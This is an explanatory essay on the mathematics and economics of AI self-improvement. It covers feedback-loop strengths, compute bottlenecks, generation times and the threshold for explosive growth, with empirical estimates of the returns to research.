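Doubling either labour or compute multiplies capability by only 1.5, but doubling both multiplies it by 2.3, because the exponents add up to 1.2. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. Someone who measured the returns to each input separately would correctly find an exponent of 0.6 for both.

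If a system supplies only labour, in proportion to its capability, the cumulative-returns exponent *a* is 0.6, and the formula *p* = 2 − 1/*a* gives a growth exponent of 0.33. If its earnings also buy compute at the same rate, *a* is 1.2 and *p* is 1.17. If capability initially grows by 100 per cent a year in both cases, a 1,024-fold gain takes 151 years with labour alone and about 4 years with labour and compute.

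*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the economic arguments, applies this reasoning to whole economies. Standard models of growth through research already have increasing returns to scale, but society can't turn extra output into extra workers as it can into extra machines. If AI could flexibly replace workers, society could turn extra output into labor too, and these models would then generally predict explosive growth.

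A defender of DragonGod could answer that the hypothesis was always about all resources together. With an exponent of 0.4 on each input, doubling both inputs multiplies capability by only 1.7, and *p* is 0.75. The growth rate then falls, as long as the inputs grow no faster than capability. Sublinear returns to all resources together is a stronger assumption than sublinear returns to each one, and measurements of one resource at a time can't establish it.

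### Multiplying along a loop and adding across loops

With more than two or three resources, we need a systematic way to track what feeds into what. Cunningham and colleagues draw a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to whatever it helps produce, and label each arrow with an elasticity. The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities along it. They add up the strengths of the loops, and acceleration sustains itself if the total exceeds 1.

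In the core loop, more efficient algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems improve algorithms faster. Suppose a 1 per cent gain in efficiency makes the next system 2 per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up algorithmic improvement by 0.4 per cent. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency then speeds up improvement by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 per cent, so the loop has a strength of 0.8.

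Efficiency also affects improvement directly, because past discoveries make the next one easier or harder to find. In Jones's equation, this second loop has a strength of 1 − β. If β is 0.5, the two loops total 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, and progress accelerates. If β is 0.9, they total 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9, and progress slows. This total is the growth exponent *p*, so the threshold is the same as before.

The strength of the core loop doesn't depend on the scale used to measure capability, and neither does research output measured directly against effort. The speed of self-improvement depends on the whole loop, of which the hard intelligence hypothesis describes only one step.

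### Revenue that buys compute and data

The core loop assumes a fixed stock of computers. In practice, a company with a better model can sell more and spend the proceeds on further development. Cunningham and colleagues include two kinds of economic loop. In one, revenue buys data and computing power for training, which make the next model more capable even if nobody discovers a better algorithm. In the other, revenue buys computing power to run experiments and AI researchers, which improve the algorithms.

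Here is an invented case with β at 0.5:

| One per cent more… | raises… | by |
|---|---|---|
| efficiency | capability | 0.5% |
| capability | the rate of algorithmic improvement | 0.5% |
| capability | revenue | 0.5% |
| training compute | capability | 0.5% |
| data | capability | 0.1% |
| compute for experiments | the rate of algorithmic improvement | 0.4% |
| compute for running AI researchers | the rate of algorithmic improvement | 0.2% |

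Spending on computers and data rises in proportion to revenue. To compare the channels, we divide those that go through algorithmic research by β, which accounts for ideas getting harder to find:

- The core loop contributes 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.5.
- Training compute and data contribute 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.3.
- Compute for research contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.3.

The total is 1.1, so progress accelerates, although no single channel comes close to 1. Removing any one channel lowers the total to 0.8 or 0.6. Every elasticity in the table is 0.5 or less, so each of these steps has sublinear returns. DragonGod's claim about "any route" therefore doesn't follow from sublinear returns to each resource.

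The total in this example is only slightly above the threshold. Both economic channels depend on revenue, and if 1 per cent more capability raised revenue by 0.4 per cent instead of 0.5, each channel would contribute 0.24. The total would then be 0.98, just below the threshold.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives the general theory behind this calculation. It models a network in which research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, while higher output funds more research everywhere. With many sectors, the elasticities form a square table, or matrix, showing how strongly each stock speeds up the growth of every other. Growth explodes if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops, is above 1.

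Suppose, for example, that 1 per cent more progress in software speeds up software research by 0.7 per cent and chip research by 0.4 per cent, and that 1 per cent more progress in chips speeds up chip research by 0.7 per cent and software research by 0.4 per cent. If only one sector improves, its exponent is 0.7 and growth slows down. If both improve together, the exponent is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 and growth accelerates. The dominant eigenvalue of the matrix of these four effects is also 1.1.

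World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* states the condition in terms of money. Growth is explosive if every dollar the economy spends on running AI models ultimately returns more than a dollar of output. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. This shows how much a little automation elsewhere can add to the software loop, but the date depends on the trends continuing.

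Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimates the chance that each loop would sustain acceleration alone at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production, with a higher chance for all three together. These figures are judgements, but the order is plausible because a new chip factory can copy an existing one, while each discovery has to be new. If chip production is the strongest loop, evidence that intelligence is hard to improve has little bearing on the most likely source of sustained acceleration.

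Economic loops have weaknesses of their own. Cunningham and colleagues assume that compute and data accumulate in proportion to output. This is reasonable for one company that can buy more chips without affecting their price. If the whole industry tries to buy more at once, prices may rise, so that 10 per cent more revenue buys less than 10 per cent more compute. Research spending could also become so large that the economy can't grow fast enough to support it. Political opposition can also block new data centres. In the United States, local resistance led developers to cancel at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026. These loops are also slower than the core loop, because it takes time to earn revenue and build data centres.

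### When one input cannot replace another

In the examples above, the elasticities stay the same however far progress goes. They may fall if research needs two inputs and only one of them grows. Suppose research output is

*R* = 2/(1/*L* + 1/*E*),

where *L* is research labour and *E* is computing power for experiments. With *L* and *E* both at 1, output is 1. Doubling both doubles output. But if *E* stays at 1, four times the labour raises output only to 1.6, a hundred times raises it to 1.98, and unlimited labour raises it to 2. Researchers end up with far more ideas than they can test.

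At the start, 1 per cent more labour raises output by 0.5 per cent. Once labour has grown a hundredfold, 1 per cent more raises output by only 0.01 per cent. Any feedback loop that depends on this step is then about 98 per cent weaker, so a total that began well above 1 may fall below 1.

The limit of 2 depends on the starting balance between labour and compute. If labour starts at 0.1 and compute at 1, output is 0.18, and unlimited labour raises it 11-fold. A laboratory with plenty of computers but few good researchers could therefore make rapid progress for a long time before experiments slowed it.

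The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. The inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. The formula for *R* has a σ of 0.5. The table compares that formula with similar ones for other values of σ, again with compute fixed at 1.

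| Research labour | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | just under 2 | 100 | 2,550 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means if AI fully replaces human researchers while the stock of computers stays fixed. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, as in the earlier examples, *p* is 1.2 in the long run if labour and compute are substitutes, so growth accelerates. If σ is exactly 1 and both inputs matter equally, *p* is 0.85. If labour and compute are complements, *p* falls towards 0.5, its value with no extra labour. Growth could then accelerate indefinitely only if ideas became easier to find as technology advanced, in which case a fixed number of human researchers would eventually produce an explosion too. Whitfill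 and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

### What laboratories' spending reveals

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of four AI companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. They measured how much more computing power per employee a company used when wages rose relative to the price of computing. A company that can easily replace people with computers should respond strongly. σ is the slope in a regression on the logarithms of these two ratios.

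The estimate was 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes. But as the leading models grow, a useful experiment may need more computing power. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version that replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its leading models. This gave an estimate of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their theory, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that more researchers bring no progress without more experiments.

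Both results come from the same spending. A unit of computing became much cheaper relative to a researcher's time, and companies bought much more of it, which looks like substitution. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments anyway, which suggests they couldn't do without them.

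The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct record of how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. The estimate doesn't depend on the exact fraction, but it is affected by any change in the fraction over time. The assumption is a particular problem for the second version, where one of the two inputs is the number of near-frontier experiments, because a fixed ratio keeps that number constant. The headcounts also included staff who did no research, and many of the wages came from job advertisements and salary websites.

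Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar. But in the first version, the estimate fell to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. The second figure is below 1, although its margin of error includes 1. I don't think the study provides much evidence for either side, but it does show how much depends on whether useful experiments have to get bigger as the models do.

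The main disagreement about ways around the bottleneck is whether better algorithms let a fixed stock of computers support more and more experiments. Forethought argues that they could, because they have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. In the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model they don't, because they increase the effective size of the leading model and of the experiment equally. Small experiments could still stand in for large ones. If researchers can learn what they need at a thousandth of the full scale, they can run a thousand experiments in place of one. That one-time gain doesn't change the long-run result, but the bottleneck will keep loosening if AI systems keep getting better at predicting large runs from small ones.

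A better test would give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this, but note that it would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Work that still needs people

Even with unlimited computers, research may stall on tasks that AI systems can't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats AI research as many complementary tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which still need people. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency determines how much work it can do on them.

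Suppose AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, σ between tasks is 0.5, and AI labour is unlimited. The human researchers can all move to the remaining tenth of the tasks, so each of these gets ten times as much human labour. The automated tasks no longer use any scarce labour, which raises the limit by another factor of ten, so output can reach 100 times what the people could produce alone. If AI can do 99 per cent of the tasks, the limit is 10,000 times. Research can therefore speed up greatly before it is fully automated, but the limit rises only if AI systems learn to do more of the tasks.

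In Tadepalli's model, acceleration sustains itself only if both efficiency and capability improve quickly enough, and the slower of the two sets the long-run pace. Learning new tasks isn't enough on its own, because each task AI takes over spreads a fixed amount of AI labour more thinly, and total output can never exceed the combined labour of people and AI. When separate feedback loops can make up for each other's weakness, we add their strengths. But requirements that can't replace one another must each be met, however strong the others are. The model leaves out compute for experiments, which could be a further requirement.

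Training compute might be another. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has mostly benefited large training runs. As an extreme case, they suppose that

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *C* is capability, *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute. With *T* fixed at 10, doubling efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but any further gain in efficiency does nothing until the company gets more compute. A loop that relies on better software alone would then stop.

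However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because their companies kept buying more computers. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a laboratory or AI system with a fixed amount of compute would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs. We can't tell from the past record how much such a search would find.

### Faster algorithms without broader ability

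So far, capability has been a single quantity that helps with both research and other work. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a version that separates narrow capability, which is useful for improving algorithms, from broad capability, which is useful in the wider economy. Only narrow capability feeds back into algorithmic research, so efficiency gains could accelerate even if AI systems got little better at other work.

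Whether broad capability also accelerates depends on how the benefit of better algorithms changes over time. Suppose the loops through narrow capability add up to 1.2, so each 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises efficiency's own growth rate by 0.2 per cent. If the same gain also reduces the elasticity of broad capability with respect to efficiency by 0.3 per cent, the growth rate of broad capability falls by about 0.1 per cent with each such gain, even though algorithms are improving faster and faster.

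A narrow acceleration could happen if computers can check the results of algorithmic research automatically, while other kinds of work need data that are slow or expensive to collect. The benefits would probably extend to mathematics and much of programming, where checking is also easy. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. It would get less help from the economic loops, since narrow systems have fewer uses that customers will pay for. But it might not stay narrow, because a system good only at improving algorithms could discover an algorithm that learns other work from far fewer examples.

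### Growth spurts

AI may also be much better at improving some parts of the training process than others. Suppose training a model takes 100 units of compute, 80 for a process that AI can improve and 20 for one that it can't. However efficient the first process becomes, training will still take at least 20 units, so overall efficiency can't rise more than fivefold.

Progress can still accelerate before it reaches that limit. In the next table, AI repeatedly doubles the efficiency of the first process, and each doubling takes 30 per cent less time than the one before.

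| Doubling of the first process | Months taken | Total cost afterwards | Monthly growth in overall efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 | 60 | 5.2% |
| 2nd | 7 | 40 | 6.0% |
| 3rd | 4.9 | 30 | 6.0% |
| 4th | 3.4 | 25 | 5.5% |
| 5th | 2.4 | 22.5 | 4.5% |
| 6th | 1.7 | 21.3 | 3.5% |

The process that AI can improve keeps getting more efficient at an accelerating rate, but overall progress speeds up only at first, then slows down as the process that AI can't improve comes to account for most of the cost. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt. In reality the slowdown would come sooner, because smaller gains in overall efficiency mean smaller gains in the capability that drives the research.

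A spurt can also end when the process AI is improving reaches its own limit. If a low-level program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may have much further to go, so the limit depends on which algorithms AI is improving. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, than with designing new model architectures.

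An experiment by METR suggests how quickly the easy gains can run out. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people had already worked hard to make faster to train. From interviews with contributors, METR estimated that each further 1 per cent increase in speed cost about 2,500 dollars in human labour. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on people kept producing gains. The agents' progress curve comes from a single run on one task. It also shows the effect of spending more on the same agents, whereas self-improvement would replace them with more capable ones that might find improvements the first agents missed.

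## Including the time each round of improvement takes

In the growth equation, every improvement helps with the next one immediately. In practice, a laboratory first has to build the improvement into a new system, train and test that system, and start using it for research. The delay between an improvement and its use in making the next one is called the generation time, and it makes capability rise in steps.

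Many feedback loops work this way. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, and the volume rises in steps. These steps are too short to hear, so a smooth curve describes the volume well enough. In AI, a step can last months or years, and a smooth curve may then be badly wrong.

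Suppose *p* is 2 and capability starts growing at 100 per cent a year. The table compares smooth growth with the growth of a system that can use its gains only at the end of each month.

| Month | Capability, smooth growth | Capability, monthly rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 11 | 12 | 4.9 |
| 12 | infinite | 6.9 |
| 15 | – | 55 |
| 18 | – | 5.9 million |

With monthly rounds, capability never becomes infinite. It is only 7 times its starting level at month 12 but almost six million times at month 18, so the absence of a singularity is not very reassuring here.

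### Fitting infinitely many rounds into a finite time

Ord proves a theorem about when growth in rounds produces a finite-time singularity. Both of these conditions must hold:

- The lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total.
- The gains add up without limit.

If the lengths of the rounds have no finite total, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, capability cannot exceed its starting level plus that total. But if the lengths have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many rounds finish by a fixed date, and together they raise capability past every finite level.

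In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in which AI systems take over the work that keeps computing speed doubling, so each doubling halves the time the next one takes. If the first takes two years, the rounds last 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years in total, and speed becomes infinite at the end of year 4. Ord retells this example, and Chalmers's later "speed explosion" has the same arithmetic.

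The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that a singularity doesn't require speed to double every round. If the machines in round *n* are *n*² times as fast as the first ones, the rounds last 2, 0.5, 0.22 years and so on, and add up to about 3.3 years. If the machines are only *n* times as fast, the rounds last 2, 1, 0.67, 0.5 years and so on, and their total grows without limit. There is then no singularity, though the machines are 1,000 times as fast as the first ones after about 15 years.

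Ord doesn't regard Solomonoff's case as realistic. Apart from the increasing effort each doubling takes, physics limits how fast a chip can run, and a factory takes time to produce a new generation of chips however fast its designers think.

### Shrinking gains with shorter rounds

DragonGod predicted in the first post that the gains from self-improvement would shrink and that later generations would take longer. Longer generations would rule out a singularity, because infinitely many of them could not fit into a finite time. Shrinking gains would not necessarily rule one out. Gains of 50, 25, 12.5 and so on, each half the last, never add up to more than 100 units, but gains of 50, 25, 16.7, 12.5 and so on, where the *n*th is 50/*n*, eventually pass any total.

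Suppose a system gains 50/*n* units in round *n*. The first round takes six months, and each later round takes half as long as the one before. The table shows what happens if the halving continues forever, and what happens if no round can take less than a week.

| Total gain | Rounds needed | Time if rounds keep halving | Time if no round is shorter than a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 11 months | 11 months |
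| 200 | 31 | just under 1 year | 18 months |
| 300 | 227 | just under 1 year | 5 years |
| 400 | 1,674 | just under 1 year | 33 years |
| 500 | about 12,400 | just under 1 year | about 240 years |

If each round takes half as long as the one before, a singularity occurs at the end of the first year, although every gain is smaller than the last. If every round takes at least a week, the same gains produce very slow growth, and each further 100 units takes about seven times as many rounds as the previous 100.

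The halving column is mathematically possible, but it's hard to see how self-improvement alone would produce it. If the system starts at 100 units, its intelligence has only about tripled after 31 rounds, but the next round has to run two billion times as fast as the first. That speed would have to come from something other than intelligence, such as faster chips.

DragonGod's later draft assumes that every generation takes the same amount of time. This assumption rules out a singularity, whatever the returns are.

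### Rounds that cannot become arbitrarily short

Even very large gains can't produce a singularity if each round has a minimum length. A system that starts with a capability of 10 and squares it every week reaches 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. After ten weeks its capability has more than a thousand digits, but it is still finite and remains so on every later date.

Doubling times can be misleading because they can shrink towards zero while the generation time stays at one week. In the first week, capability rises tenfold, which is the same as doubling every 2.1 days. It doubles every 1.1 days in the second week and about every 13 hours in the third. For the same reason, Ord warns against treating rising growth rates as a sign of a coming singularity. If capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the next and so on, it would pass a thousand times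 its starting level in the fourteenth month, but it would never become infinite. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, reach a similar result by adding a delay to Jones's equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*(*t*)^(1−β) × *A*(*t* − *D*)^λ.

Here *c* is a constant, *A*(*t*) is the best efficiency reached so far, and *A*(*t* − *D*) is the efficiency of the systems now doing the research, which date from a time *D* earlier. If *D* is three months, the systems that will do the next three months' research already exist. They supply a finite amount of labour, so they make finite progress. The same argument applies to each following three months, so efficiency never becomes infinite, whatever the value of *r*, the return to research.

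When *r* is above 1, growth is still extremely fast, because in the long run each delay multiplies the logarithm of efficiency by *r*. If *r* is 1.386, a value Li and colleagues use only as an illustration, and the delay is three months, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. A system at 100 times its starting efficiency would reach 10,000 times after one such period and 100 million times after two. When *r* is below 1, a fixed delay matters less over time, because efficiency changes by a smaller percentage during each delay. The result assumes that all feedback is delayed, so it doesn't cover a system in which some improvements help immediately.

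The length of a round may also depend on chance. In another model by Li and colleagues, which has no minimum length, the wait for the next improvement is random but gets shorter on average as capability rises. If every improvement doubles capability and *p* is 1.39, the first wait averages 4.5 months, and each later wait averages 24 per cent less than the one before. Chance doesn't change the threshold, so a singularity is still certain if *p* is above 1 and impossible otherwise, but it makes the date much less predictable. In this example, the singularity arrives after 19 months on average, and between 10 and 32 months in 90 per cent of cases. If each improvement adds only 1 per cent, that range narrows to between 15.5 and 18 months, because many small waits average out.

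Large, rare improvements also make acceleration hard to notice in time. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who sees every improvement and knows how often they came at the start. The observer has to tell this acceleration from steady exponential growth with at most a 5 per cent chance of error. If every improvement doubles capability, the observer needs to see nine of them. On average, that takes 17 months and leaves less than two months before the singularity. Real observers would know less, since they can't see every improvement inside a company or be sure what counts as one.

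### Burtsev's hardness and feedback gain

Real rounds of improvement probably have a minimum length, so it is more useful to ask whether each improvement leads to a larger or smaller one in the next round than whether capability becomes infinite. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models this with two quantities. Hardness, *h*, is the rate at which research productivity falls as capability rises. Feedback gain, *g*, is the rate at which more capable AI systems raise research productivity once they are in use.

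Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, by how much the cost of completing a fixed set of research tasks to the same standard has fallen. Suppose *h* is 2, *g* is 3, and a laboratory gains an extra 0.01 units of capability by luck.

1. The easiest remaining improvements are now behind it, so research becomes 2 per cent less productive immediately (0.01 × *h*).
2. After the delay, better AI systems make research 3 per cent more productive (0.01 × *g*).
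3. The boost is larger than the loss, so the lucky gain grows.

If *g* were 1, the boost would not make up for the loss, and the extra gain would fade. The ratio *g*/*h* therefore has a threshold at 1. Burtsev calls this ratio a reproduction number, as in epidemiology, where an outbreak grows if each case causes more than one new case on average.

The general derivation follows the same steps. If capability is rising at speed *v* and gets a small extra amount *e*, then

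d*e*/d*t* = −*vh* × *e*(*t*) + *vg* × *e*(*t* − τ),

where τ is the delay. The first term is the loss from harder research and the second is the delayed boost. At the threshold, a constant *e* makes the two terms cancel, so *g* = *h*. The speed *v* multiplies both terms and drops out. A laboratory that hires more people or buys more computers may progress faster without changing whether its improvements amplify themselves.

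This is the same threshold as in the growth equation. If capability is the logarithm of efficiency and AI does all the research, *h* is Jones's β and *g* is his λ. The ratio *g*/*h* is then λ/β, which is *r*.

Burtsev also allows for research gains that don't reach the next system. AI-written research may fail its evaluations, wait for a human reviewer or never be used in a training run. If only three quarters of the potential gain reaches the next system, a laboratory with *r* at 1.2 has a ratio of 0.9 and stays below the threshold, even though its returns on research are superlinear.

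The delay doesn't affect the threshold either, but it limits how fast an extra gain can grow. With *h* at 2, *g* at 3 and a delay of six months, the extra gain grows by 9 per cent a year if capability is rising by 0.1 units a year. If research goes ten times as fast, it grows by 53 per cent a year, and if research goes a hundred times as fast, by 109 per cent. It can't grow by more than 125 per cent a year however fast research goes, because each six-month round can multiply it by at most *g*/*h* = 1.5. For a delay of τ, the limiting growth rate is ln(*g*/*h*)/τ. Once growth is close to that limit, it can speed up much more only if the rounds get shorter or the ratio rises.

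Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is a poor test of whether AI is amplifying its own improvement. A company below the threshold can progress quickly by spending a lot, while one that has just crossed it may see almost no change at first. The ratio also describes only small changes around the current path, so a value above 1 today doesn't mean growth will continue indefinitely.

### How a nearing limit ends the amplification

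Suppose a given approach to AI can't take capability beyond 1 on some scale. Burtsev assumes that research productivity falls as (1 − *x*)², where *x* is current capability. Hardness is then 2/(1 − *x*), which is 2 at the start, 4 halfway to the limit and 20 at nine tenths of the way, and goes to infinity at the limit. If the feedback gain stays finite, the ratio must fall below 1 before capability reaches the limit. A new approach could move the limit outwards and start another period of amplification, so there might be several such periods with slower progress in between.

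Burtsev simulated this with current capability at 0, artificial general intelligence (AGI, broadly competent at a chosen set of tasks) at 0.5 and artificial superintelligence (ASI) at 0.8. The delay is six months. The share of the potential feedback gain that is realised starts at one half and rises towards 1 as capability increases. Burtsev set the time to AGI without feedback at 24 years to match a survey in which the median expert expected AGI in 2050. The scenarios differ only in the potential feedback gain.

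| Scenario | Potential feedback gain | Highest ratio of gain to hardness | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weak amplification | 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Feedback speeds up progress even when the ratio never gets near 1. In the smooth scaling scenario, it brings ASI forward by 22 years. In the weak amplification scenario, the ratio is above 1 only while capability is between about 0.11 and 0.30, and it is below 1 all the way from AGI to ASI. Progress slows throughout that stretch but is still fast, as it can be after a jump in research effort. Getting from AGI to ASI takes 12 years instead of 72, because feedback has by then made research about 4 to 9 times as productive as it would otherwise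 be.

In the first two scenarios, going from AGI to ASI takes longer than reaching AGI, as DragonGod predicted. In the other three it takes less time, and in the last two much less, because the ratio stays above 1 for at least part of the way from AGI to ASI.

These scenarios are illustrations, and Burtsev says they aren't forecasts. No data determine the feedback gain or the hardness, and Burtsev chose values that produce different kinds of behaviour. The positions of AGI and ASI are also arbitrary. Moving ASI from 0.8 to 0.9 would raise the total time without feedback from 96 to 216 years.

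Another set of scenarios has three groups of researchers who learn from one another. Each group can be below the threshold on its own while the network as a whole is above it.

| Scenario | Research effort (1 = reference) | Delay | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1 | about 4 months | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open sharing | 0.8 | 6 months | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1 year | 9.0 | 4.5 |

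Global competition reaches AGI first, but open sharing gets from AGI to ASI fastest and with a third less effort. The delay only partly explains this, because Burtsev also varied how much the groups learn from one another.

### What sets the shortest round

The shortest possible round depends on what AI is improving. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, the software loop has the shortest delays, because a laboratory only has to train a new model. Chip production has the longest, because someone has to build a factory. Ord gives a range from seconds to decades:

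- **Scaffolds.** An AI system can rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. Ord expects such gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.
- **Training.** Improving pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, takes months. An AI system might make training faster, but probably can't bring the time close to zero.
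- **Experiments.** Some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. More computers don't remove the wait between them.
- **Chips.** Developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method for printing the most advanced chips, could take decades.

Once rounds can't get any shorter, capability over time approaches a straight line if every round adds the same amount, or an exponential if every round adds the same percentage. Ord finds the exponential case quite plausible.

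Suppose each round raises capability by 10 per cent. The first round takes six months, and each one after that is 10 per cent shorter until rounds reach a minimum of one week. Growth starts at 21 per cent a year and speeds up for almost five years, when capability reaches 19 times its starting level. It then grows steadily, by a factor of about 140 a year. At year 5, capability is only about 50 times its starting level, whereas without the minimum there would be a singularity at that date.

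A minimum of three months per round would change the outcome far more. With the same 10 per cent gain per round, growth would never exceed 46 per cent a year, a much more ordinary pace. This comparison assumes that a short round brings as large a gain as a long one. A laboratory that cuts a training run from six months to one week also loses most of the run's computation unless it adds computers, so the gain may shrink too.

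### What sets the ceiling

Steady exponential growth can't last for ever either. When capability approaches a ceiling, the curve bends and levels off, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes several places where that could happen:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments to learn about the world and can lose a game in which the other side has the advantage.
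- **Available resources.** A system that used a whole galaxy might be more intelligent than one limited to our solar system, but expanding that far would take a very long time.
- **The kind of hardware or algorithm.** Even the best possible silicon chip or neural network may fall well short of some other design.
- **Training data.** Existing data leave out much of what people know from context or can't put into words, and a system may be unable to collect enough of it.
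- **The starting system.** Flaws in the first AI system, or the growing complexity of its successors, might halt progress before any of these limits.

Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at very different levels of capability. The level also determines whether the minimum length of a round matters. In the example with weekly rounds, a ceiling at ten times the starting capability would stop progress before rounds shortened to a week.

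Some limits on AI capability rise over time. In Burtsev's model of physical limits, running ASI takes 100 times as much effective compute as running AGI, and the supply of compute grows by about 28 per cent a year. If the world has eight times as much compute as AGI needs when the software for it is ready, the weak amplification scenario still takes 11.8 years to get from AGI to ASI. If it has only twice as much, hardware delays ASI, and the wait is about 15.6 years under the same settings. If it has three quarters of what AGI needs, AGI itself comes more than a year late. When compute is short, the capability in use rises only as fast as new hardware allows, even if better software is ready.

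## Putting measured values into the threshold

Whether better AI research is self-reinforcing depends on *r*, the return to research. The values of *r* used so far have mostly been illustrative. Researchers estimate the actual value by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. If efficiency grows by 2 per cent a year while the number of researchers grows by 4 per cent, *r* is 0.5. When growth is fast, they have to divide the logarithms of the yearly growth factors instead. If a field becomes nine times as efficient each year while its research input triples, *r* is 2, because tripling twice gives a factor of nine.

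The division is valid only if both quantities have been growing steadily. The result can also depend heavily on what one counts as efficiency and what one counts as research.

### Estimates from other industries

The best-known estimates come from Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two other economists, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They measured the efficiency of the US economy by total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. It grew by 1.41 per cent a year between 1948 and 2014. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing spending on intellectual property by the earnings of men with at least four years of college, and found that it grew by 5.15 per cent a year. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives an *r* of 0.27, while their method gives about 0.32. At 0.32, each doubling of productivity takes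 about nine times as much research effort as the one before.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, fitted a model with random ups and downs to the same data and got 0.25. They also couldn't rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. Productivity and the number of researchers rose so closely together that 66 yearly observations gave only about as much information for separating λ from β as three would. Erdil and colleagues conclude that the estimate of 0.32 should persuade only people who already believe that more researchers produced the growth.

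Computer hardware is at the other extreme. Forethought cites Tom Davidson's earlier estimate that *r* has historically been about 7 for hardware, and about 5 for graphics processors between 2006 and 2022, though both figures may be too high. So *r* can be high even in semiconductors, Thorstad's example of falling research productivity. Because values in other industries range from 0.3 to 7, we need data on AI software itself.

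### Estimates for software

Erdil and colleagues had their best software data for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They counted about 99 Elo points as a doubling of efficiency, because that is roughly what a player gains from twice the computing time. They measured research input by the number of tests developers ran each day on Stockfish's shared testing platform.

Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent, so simple division gives an *r* of 2.4. The full model, fitted to 255 data points, gives 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. If a system with these returns did all its own research, its growth would accelerate if *r* were 2.4 and slow down if it were 0.825. Division is unreliable here because progress was uneven. Efficiency jumped in 2020, when Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to judge positions. The model's estimate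 is better, but the true value could still be above 1, which is only a little more than one standard error away.

For each of four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only the average time efficiency took to double. They used the number of people publishing papers in the field as the research input. They started with a wide range of possible values for *r*, from 0.03 to 37.5, and used the doubling time to narrow it.

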